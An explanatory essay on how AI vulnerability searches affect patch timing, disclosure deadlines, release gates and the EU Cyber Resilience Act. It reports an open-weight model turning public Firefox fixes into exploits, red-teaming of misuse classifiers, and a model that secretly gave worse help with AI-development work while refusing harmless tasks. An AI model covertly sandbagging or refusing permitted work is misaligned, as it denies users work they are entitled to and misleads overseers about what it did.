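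Attackers have been able to learn about flaws from published fixes for decades, but doing so in time to use them took skill and speed. In October 2026, Mozilla reported signs that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could use some of its fixes to exploit older versions of Firefox (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*). Stronger models had found the original bugs. Defenders with an unreleased model can therefore help attackers who have a weaker one, because a published fix narrows the search for the flaw.

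An experiment at the research group Epoch AI supports Mozilla's concern. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions tested, which Mozilla had released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole project cost more than $100,000. On the most recent versions, the model also needed a second flaw that wasn't public, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. The same model failed against Chrome at a similar total cost, but Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

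The researchers ran this test on their own machines, so it shows what attackers could do rather than what they are doing. Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable speed-up in real attacks, but the two findings are compatible if few criminals have tried this yet. A company planning its updates should probably give more weight to the experiment, because it has to prepare before any speed-up shows in the attack statistics.

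Mozilla has responded mainly by releasing faster. Braun and Kerschbaumer date the new schedule to September, and Antipov reports that Mozilla halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. Mozilla also resumed withholding regression tests until the fix has shipped, since a test can reveal how the flaw works. Bug reports stay private until most users have the update.

Mozilla plans to go further by publishing fixes for sandbox escapes and fixes for flaws inside the sandbox at different times. A full attack usually requires both kinds of flaw, so an attacker who studies the latest fix would get only one of the two. Mozilla hasn't said when this will start, and it doesn't want the change to slow down repairs.

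Weekly updates may still be too slow, because Ament and colleagues' exploits took less than two days. If a fix can become public at any moment in the week and ships with the next weekly update, it waits three and a half days on average, and about 71% of fixes wait longer than two days. With two updates a week, which Google is piloting for Chrome, the average wait falls to one and three quarter days, and about 43% of fixes wait longer than two days. These figures exclude release testing, which can take several days for browsers.

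Users can also delay a fix, because Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when it restarts, and many people leave their browser open for days. Google says this wait can contribute significantly to the risk, since its own triage, repair, testing and release take only one or two days. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is ready and no window is open. Google is also working on a way to replace parts of the running browser without a restart.

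### Flaws in code that belongs to someone else

Most products contain components from other companies or from open-source projects. Chrome and its related projects depend on more than 2,300 of them, and about 1,700 reach users in some form. A company that finds a flaw in such a component can repair its own copy, but everyone else who uses the component remains exposed.

The usual solution is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw to the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. The custom is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes first. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise ignore the report, and the extra weeks after a patch give users time to install it.

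AI searches strain this system because one finder can send more reports than a project can handle. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company won't send a large batch to one project without first trying to agree on a manageable pace. Anthropic suggests fixes where it can and labels them so that maintainers know their origin.

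The same policy shortens the deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and less serious ones after 45 days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

The best argument for cutting the time by two thirds, even though maintainers are asking for more, is that flaws don't stay secret as long as they used to. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had probably found them too. An attacker could have done the same. But a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more engineers, and if a volunteer can't finish a fix in 30 days, attackers will learn about the flaw from its publication before any user can repair it.

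The deadlines may be less strict in practice than they look. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed after the 90-day limit, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. The delay was probably better for users than publishing on time, but a maintainer who expects Anthropic to miss its own deadlines has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

More help for maintainers would do more than a change of deadline. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites (*Policy Pulse*, 2026), which gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Google and others also gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with reports. It's too early to say whether either has increased the number of patches.

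A company about to launch a product can act without waiting for the component's maintainers. It can write a fix and offer it to them, switch off the affected feature, or block the dangerous input in its own code, as the chat program in the earlier example does with long titles. It also needs to adopt fixes that others have already made, which is why Google is moving all of Chrome's outside components to automatic updates, with checks for other risks in the new versions.

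### Why the list of findings needs protection

A list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws is very useful to an attacker. It saves weeks of searching, shows which flaws are serious and often includes an input that triggers each one. Anthropic's list must be among the most dangerous. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers by that route. Even if many of the others are duplicates, the company probably holds thousands of working descriptions of flaws in software that other people use every day.

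Anthropic still wants to prove later what it had found and when, so for each finding it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. Anthropic adds the severity to the ledger after the maintainers have received the report, but withholds the project's name until the disclosure period ends because attackers would know where to look from the name alone.

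A company that tests its own product also accumulates a list of unrepaired flaws, probably in more places than it realises. The findings are in the test harness's database and the bug tracker, and recordings of the model's sessions may contain complete attacks. If the company borrowed the model, the model's developer may have a copy too. It makes sense to limit access to all of these to the people working on the repairs, and to treat a leak of the list as seriously as a leak of customers' passwords.

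Too much secrecy is also risky. If two companies use the same flawed component and neither may talk about it, one may stay exposed after the other finds the flaw. Members of Congress raised a similar concern about limits on what Glasswing partners could disclose. Anthropic then eased the limits, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, and partners may now share findings with other firms, governments, maintainers and the public. Each partner is now responsible for deciding who can safely know about a flaw before the fix is ready.

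### Scanning each change before it is merged

A flaw is easiest to repair before the new code is merged into the product, while the programmer still remembers how the code works. Several companies therefore have AI models review each proposed change.

In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's software projects, began to show AI security findings next to proposed code changes. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) explains that the feature covers programming languages its older scanner doesn't support, and labels the AI findings. GitHub gives no results. Antipov reports that Mozilla now checks new changes too, but Mozilla hasn't published a count either.

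Google reports that its AI tools, which run every 24 hours over all changes to Chrome, kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026, at least one of them serious. This is some of the only numerical evidence that AI searches stop flaws before release, though the flaws may already have been in the shared code when the daily run caught them. Google also uses models to check changes as programmers submit them, but gives no separate figure for those checks.

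Google doesn't say how many flaws got past the scan. In the earlier test of AI agents on code changes, each of the best agents found about three quarters of the known vulnerabilities. If Google's tools did equally well, they would have missed about seven flaws in the month they blocked 20. The number could easily be higher, because the test included only flaws that people eventually found.

Some flaws are also hard to see in a single change. Google describes code that is safe until a small, unrelated change elsewhere makes it dangerous, much like the three harmless edits that combined at HackerOne. Google says models can catch these cases before the change is merged if they also consider the surrounding code, but it gives no example. Chrome's team still scans the whole program repeatedly, because results vary by chance between runs and because models improve.

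## Deciding whether to ship

By launch day, a company usually has confirmed flaws it hasn't fixed, reports nobody has checked, and an unknown number of flaws its testing missed. Somebody has to decide whether to ship the product anyway.

### Four possible decisions

A company can ship the product as it is, ship it with a feature switched off or access limited, fix the flaws and test again, or postpone the launch without setting a new date.

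Suppose a new photo app uses the image library from earlier. If its only known flaw is a crash that users can cause by editing a settings file on their own phones, the company can reasonably ship. If an image from a stranger can take over the app, the company can launch on time without the feature that opens such images, or repair the library and test again. Holding the launch makes sense when the engineers don't know how to fix a serious flaw, or when the test itself failed, for instance because the model refused most of its tasks and left most of the app unchecked.

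Limiting access reduces the number of possible victims, but it doesn't make a flaw harder to exploit, and one of the first thousand users may be an attacker. Limited access works best when the company can vet those users, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Astra to approved security organisations first.

The decision also depends on whether the product is new. Delaying a new product exposes nobody to security flaws, unless customers must keep using an older, less secure product in the meantime. An update to an existing product often fixes flaws that customers already have. Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes, and holding it for a week to examine a new feature would have left users without them for another week. Where possible, a company should ship the fixes separately and hold only the new feature.

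### What a release gate contains

A release gate is a rule that a product must satisfy before it ships. Companies set it early because judgement tends to suffer in the last week before a launch. By then the advertising has started, and a flaw that would have looked serious earlier can seem like a rare case that can wait for the next version.

Microsoft's security bug bar is a well-known gate of this kind. In its 2010 guide to secure development, Microsoft gives the example of a bar that allows no known vulnerabilities rated "critical" or "important" at release, and tells teams never to relax the bar once they have set it. Microsoft's sample bar bases the ratings on who the attacker is and what they can do. For example, a flaw that lets an anonymous attacker run commands on a server is critical.

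Version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2022, covers more of the process. It recommends that organisations define criteria for security checks, track them throughout development, and record approvals, rejections and requests for exceptions. Each organisation chooses its own criteria. Both documents are older than the AI searches described here, and neither specifies how much searching is enough.

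Netskope connects testing to the decision to ship most directly. It wants reports that its engineers can act on before a release reaches customers, and writes that when a model can run a whole simulated attack, "the output turns into a release gate". However, the company gives no threshold for shipping and mentions no release that it held. The drivers and client it tested had already been released to customers. Its findings could serve as a gate, but only once someone has decided which ones would stop a launch.

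A complete gate for the photo app might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Severity threshold | No confirmed, reachable flaw that the company's engineers rate high or critical |
| Test effort | 200 completed runs, spread over all the code that handles outside data |
| Model | The strongest model the company can use four weeks before launch |
| Retest after repair | The original attack, the regression tests and a new search of the changed code |
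| Time limit | Engineers settle each suspected serious flaw within five working days or treat it as real |
| Decision-maker | The head of product security, by name |
| Exceptions | A written reason, an executive's signature and an expiry date |

The severity threshold is of little use without a required amount of testing, because a team that runs no tests will find no flaws. Refused runs shouldn't count toward that amount. The engineers should rate the flaws themselves, since models often overrate their severity. Before setting small flaws aside, the engineers should also check whether any of them combine into a serious one.

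The choice of model needs a cut-off date because new models now arrive so often that a company which always waited for the next one would never launch. But if a much stronger model goes on general sale after the cut-off, say a week before the launch, attackers will have it on the first day, so the gate should require another search with it.

When a scanner produces reports faster than people can check them, many serious reports may still be unconfirmed at launch. A threshold that covers only confirmed flaws ignores these reports. Treating unconfirmed reports as real after a time limit gives the company a reason to check them. Exceptions also need an expiry date, because a team allowed to ship with a flaw "for now" has little reason to come back to it.

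An emergency fix needs a shorter check before release. If attackers are already using a flaw, delaying the fix for 200 runs over the whole app would do more harm than good. Retesting only the changed code, for perhaps a day at most, would still catch some fixes that break something else.

### When another round is worth the wait

A gate sets the minimum amount of testing. A company that has met it may still wonder whether to search once more. It should do so if

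expected harm averted > cost of delay + harm from postponed fixes

The harm averted is the number of serious flaws the round would find, times the chance that attackers would use each one before the company would otherwise have fixed it, times the damage from each. The damage is zero for a new product. The table applies this rule to a two-week round, using invented figures.

| | New app | Update to an app in use |
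|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws the round would find | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that attackers use each one first | 10% | 10% |
| Damage from each flaw they use | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected harm averted** | **$600,000** | **$600,000** |
| Cost of two weeks' delay | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Known serious flaws whose fixes must wait | 0 | 10 |
| Chance per week that attackers use each of those | Not applicable | 2% |
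| Harm from postponed fixes | $0 | $800,000 |
| **Total cost of waiting** | **$400,000** | **$900,000** |
| Better choice | Test again | Ship |

Delaying the update costs less because customers already have a working version and keep paying for it. But the delay leaves ten known flaws open for two more weeks. Each has a 4% chance of being attacked in that time, and each attack would cost $2 million, which adds $800,000 to the expected cost of the delay.

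For the new app, the answer depends mainly on the 10% chance of an attack. If the chance is below about 6.7%, the company should ship. Suppose the 10% assumes the company would not search again for a year. If it instead ran the same search right after launch and delivered the fixes within five weeks, the flaws would be exposed for only about a tenth as long. The chance of an attack would then be about 1%, and the round before launch would avert only about $60,000 in expected losses.

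An early launch makes more sense for websites, because their owners can replace faulty code for everybody within hours. The case for waiting is stronger for products that are hard to update, such as a heart monitor or a factory controller. Searching for flaws right after launch helps much less with these products, because the flawed version may stay in use for years.

The decision about the update depends most on the 2% weekly chance that attackers use a flaw customers already have. If the chance is 1%, the total cost of waiting falls to $500,000 and the company should test again. 1% might be right if only the company knows about the flaws, but it is probably much too low if the fixes are already visible in public code, since Ament and colleagues' model took less than two days to turn such fixes into exploits.

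The company can do better than either choice if it can separate the fixes from the new feature. Suppose the three undiscovered flaws are all in the feature. If the company ships the fixes now and delays only the feature, it averts the same $600,000 of harm for $100,000. However, engineers then have to build and test a new version that has the fixes but not the feature.

Companies should apply the rule again after each round. If a second round on the new app would find half as many flaws, it would avert $300,000 of harm but still cost $400,000, so the company should stop after the first. A stronger model could justify another round if it increased the number of flaws that round would find.

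The number of flaws is hard to estimate, for the reasons given earlier, and so is the damage. An average also treats a 1% chance of losing $200 million the same as a certain loss of $2 million, although the larger loss might bankrupt the company. The rule still helps people find what they disagree about. Two managers who both want a secure product may disagree only about how soon attackers would find a flaw, and they can look for evidence on that.

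### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

The clearest recent decisions to delay a product have involved AI models themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing down AI development. He argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers are willing or required to delay it when they see signs of trouble.

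He announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls.

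The release pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve. Johnson's article gives its length as six weeks, but that figure refers to a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, as the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treats the two decisions separately.

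The release pause resembles a gate, since Anthropic compared a safeguard with a standard and held the models when the safeguard fell short. But Anthropic was testing safeguards, not searching ordinary code for vulnerabilities. A classifier can fail even if its code has no faults, because somebody finds a wording that it doesn't recognise.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's results with those of bug bounties it ran between April and September, aiming for the system to find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined. It declared this goal met in October. It isn't clear whether the system's results led to the pause.

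A gate for classifiers also needs a limit on how many harmless requests they block. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model secretly gave worse help with building new AI models. Users objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the refusals visible. In late November some users again accused Claude of quietly spoiling harmless AI development work. Wright (2026) notes in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that it's unclear whether the documented safeguards were responsible. Sceptics made the broader accusation that talk of safety hides an attempt to hold back competitors.

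Other critics think Anthropic's standard is too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the level of safety that Anthropic presents to its rivals as an example "still woefully inadequate". He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing when this is against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

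Outsiders can't settle this for the release pause either unless they can see the standard and the classifiers' results. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcements, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That is weak evidence that delay costs a company little, because the price may have risen for other reasons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes unconfirmed rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in breaking encryption.

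In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI slowed Astra's release, and in late September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

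A company can also keep a model for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to offer it to customers. Customers can't misuse such a model, but it can still do damage inside the company, so Anthropic's limit on internal use matters as well as its release pause.

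Holding back a model that finds vulnerabilities also delays repairs to other companies' products. In June, a government order led Anthropic to cut off all users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that this frustrated security companies that had just begun to experiment with the models. That halt didn't follow a failed test, but delaying a launch because of one would do the same kind of harm by postponing fixes.

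None of the published accounts from Mozilla, Google, Cloudflare, Okta, HackerOne and Netskope describes the company delaying an ordinary product because of what a model found. HackerOne fixed its critical flaw within two days, and Google mentions no delay to Chrome from the flaws that its daily scans blocked. Companies may be able to fix most findings before the planned launch date, and they have little reason to announce that a product was late because it was insecure. Most of the software they searched had also already launched.

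### The Cyber Resilience Act

One part of a release gate is now law in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require makers to sell these products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

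This rule does not apply yet. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027, while the duty to report attacks started on 11 September 2026. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, gives both dates. It also says that the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 is not binding, although enforcement authorities are likely to follow it.

The words "exploitable" and "known" determine how strict the rule is. *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026), published by the compliance software company Sorena AI, summarises the Commission's views as of March. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions, so a flaw that works only in a laboratory may not count. Existing protections also matter, so the chat program that rejects long image titles before they reach the faulty library could probably go on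 sale, but a photo app that opened the same titles unchecked could not.

The draft guidance treated a flaw as known if it appeared in a prominent public database, if a researcher had reported it privately, or if the maker's own testing had found it. Under that definition, a flaw that an AI search confirms a week before launch would count as known. The Commission has since published its final guidance, so companies need to check whether it kept this definition.

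In Sorena AI's reading, a promise to patch the product later is not enough. But the draft also told makers who find a flaw shortly before launch to judge from its severity and likely effects whether they could still sell the product safely. These two statements are hard to reconcile if the flaw is clearly exploitable. The second probably lets makers use their judgment in doubtful cases, such as a flaw exploitable only with an unlikely combination of settings, but not ship a product with a serious known flaw.

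The rule applies when the maker places a product on the market. If somebody finds a flaw while the product is on its way to customers, the maker doesn't have to fix it before delivery but must still deal with it during the support period. Makers can also release unfinished test versions that don't comply with the rule, provided they label them clearly and offer them only for testing and for a limited time. A company can therefore legally choose limited access instead of holding the release.

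The reporting duties depend on attacks, not test results. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that a maker must report a vulnerability when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Makers must also report severe security incidents affecting their products. Flaws confined to a development environment matter for reporting only if they could compromise products in use.

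Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month, counted from the 72-hour notification according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers report to ENISA and national response teams through a website that ENISA runs, which was live by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

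These duties already apply to products that went on sale before December 2027, and they continue after a maker stops supporting a product. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, they also cover flaws in other companies' components if attackers can exploit those flaws in the maker's product, and they apply to companies outside the EU that sell there.

### Whether the rule discourages looking

Suppose two companies make similar apps, each with ten exploitable flaws. One searches thoroughly, finds all ten and repairs eight by the planned launch date, but has to wait because it knows about the other two. The other doesn't search, knows of no flaws and launches on time with all ten. On its own, the EU's rule would penalize the company with the safer product. Microsoft's bug bar has the same weakness if nobody sets a minimum amount of testing.

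The Act partly closes this gap by requiring effective, regular tests and security appropriate to the product's risks. The second company would probably violate these requirements. But an authority can count known flaws more easily than it can judge whether a company searched hard enough, so one might run a minimal search with an old model and call it an effective test.

The rule could also encourage companies to search for flaws after launch instead of before, because a flaw found before launch can stop it, while one found afterward only has to be fixed without delay. A company that cares mainly about its schedule might therefore wait until after launch to use its strongest model. Customers would still benefit from the search, but they would be exposed until they had installed the fixes.

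A company can also use a backlog of unchecked reports as an excuse, arguing that it doesn't yet know which are real. The draft guidance allowed some time for checking but stressed that makers should investigate promptly. It left open how long a company with several hundred reports may take. A time limit like the one in the example gate would settle this.

A company also has good reasons to look for flaws before launch. Once a product is on sale, outsiders can search it too, and they now often find the same flaws with the same models. A company that avoids looking may soon have to report an attack within 24 hours. Finding a flaw creates no duty to report it to the authorities unless an attacker has used it.

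The discouragement is probably weakest for browsers and other popular software, which outsiders will search for flaws anyway. It may be stronger for the maker of an obscure device that few researchers will buy. The launch rule does not take effect for another year, so there is no record yet of how companies respond. Authorities could reduce the problem by asking each maker which models it used, how many runs it completed and when, and by giving credit to companies that found and repaired many flaws.

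### Who should decide

Product managers know best what a delay would cost, because they understand the contracts, the competition and what customers need. But their employers often judge them on launch dates, and much of the damage from a flaw falls on customers. In the example of the new app, each attack does $2 million of damage. If the company would bear only a quarter of that, a manager who counts only the company's losses would value another round at $150,000 instead of the full $600,000, and would ship.

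Legal liability can narrow that difference. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with future AI laws. Mowshowitz agrees but says liability isn't enough on its own. A customer who loses money may never learn which flaw caused the loss, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays.

Security staff have the opposite bias. People blame them for a break-in but rarely for a late product, so they have reason to ask for another round of testing. They may also underrate the harm from postponed fixes if they see every delay as the safe choice. Still, they understand the evidence best and can tell whether a reported flaw is real and whether an attacker could reach it in the finished product.

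Outside reviewers have less to gain from an early launch, though those the company pays may want to be hired again. They also need access to secret code and time to learn how the product works. They can still be wrong, as the disagreements over severity between Anthropic's reviewers and the maintainers of open-source projects suggest. For a weekly browser update, the benefit of an outside review of each release would not justify the delay to fixes.

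Under Microsoft's 2010 guide, a security adviser reviews the product before release and can refuse to approve it. If the adviser and the product team can't agree, the team has to meet the requirements or take the dispute to senior executives. This sensibly prevents the team from quietly overruling the adviser or the adviser from blocking a launch forever. However, the executives may share the team's wish to launch, so the company should record the reasons for their decisions and review them if an attack follows.

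Outsiders can do more when a mistake could hurt people far beyond the company's customers. Amodei proposes compulsory testing of AI models by government agencies or organisations they license, and Anthropic has given outside evaluators such as METR access similar to that of its employees. Such access lets evaluators see failed tests that a company might prefer not to mention, but it doesn't necessarily let them stop a release. Amodei suggests that a federal centre could get the power to decide when a pause is needed.

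For most ordinary products, security staff should apply the gate, and one named executive should be able to grant exceptions. Outside reviewers can check the gate and a sample of the exceptions once or twice a year, without delaying any fixes. If a small firm has no security staff, it could ask the partner that runs its model to apply the gate. The partner shouldn't also grant exceptions, because it has an incentive to please the firm, which is its paying customer.
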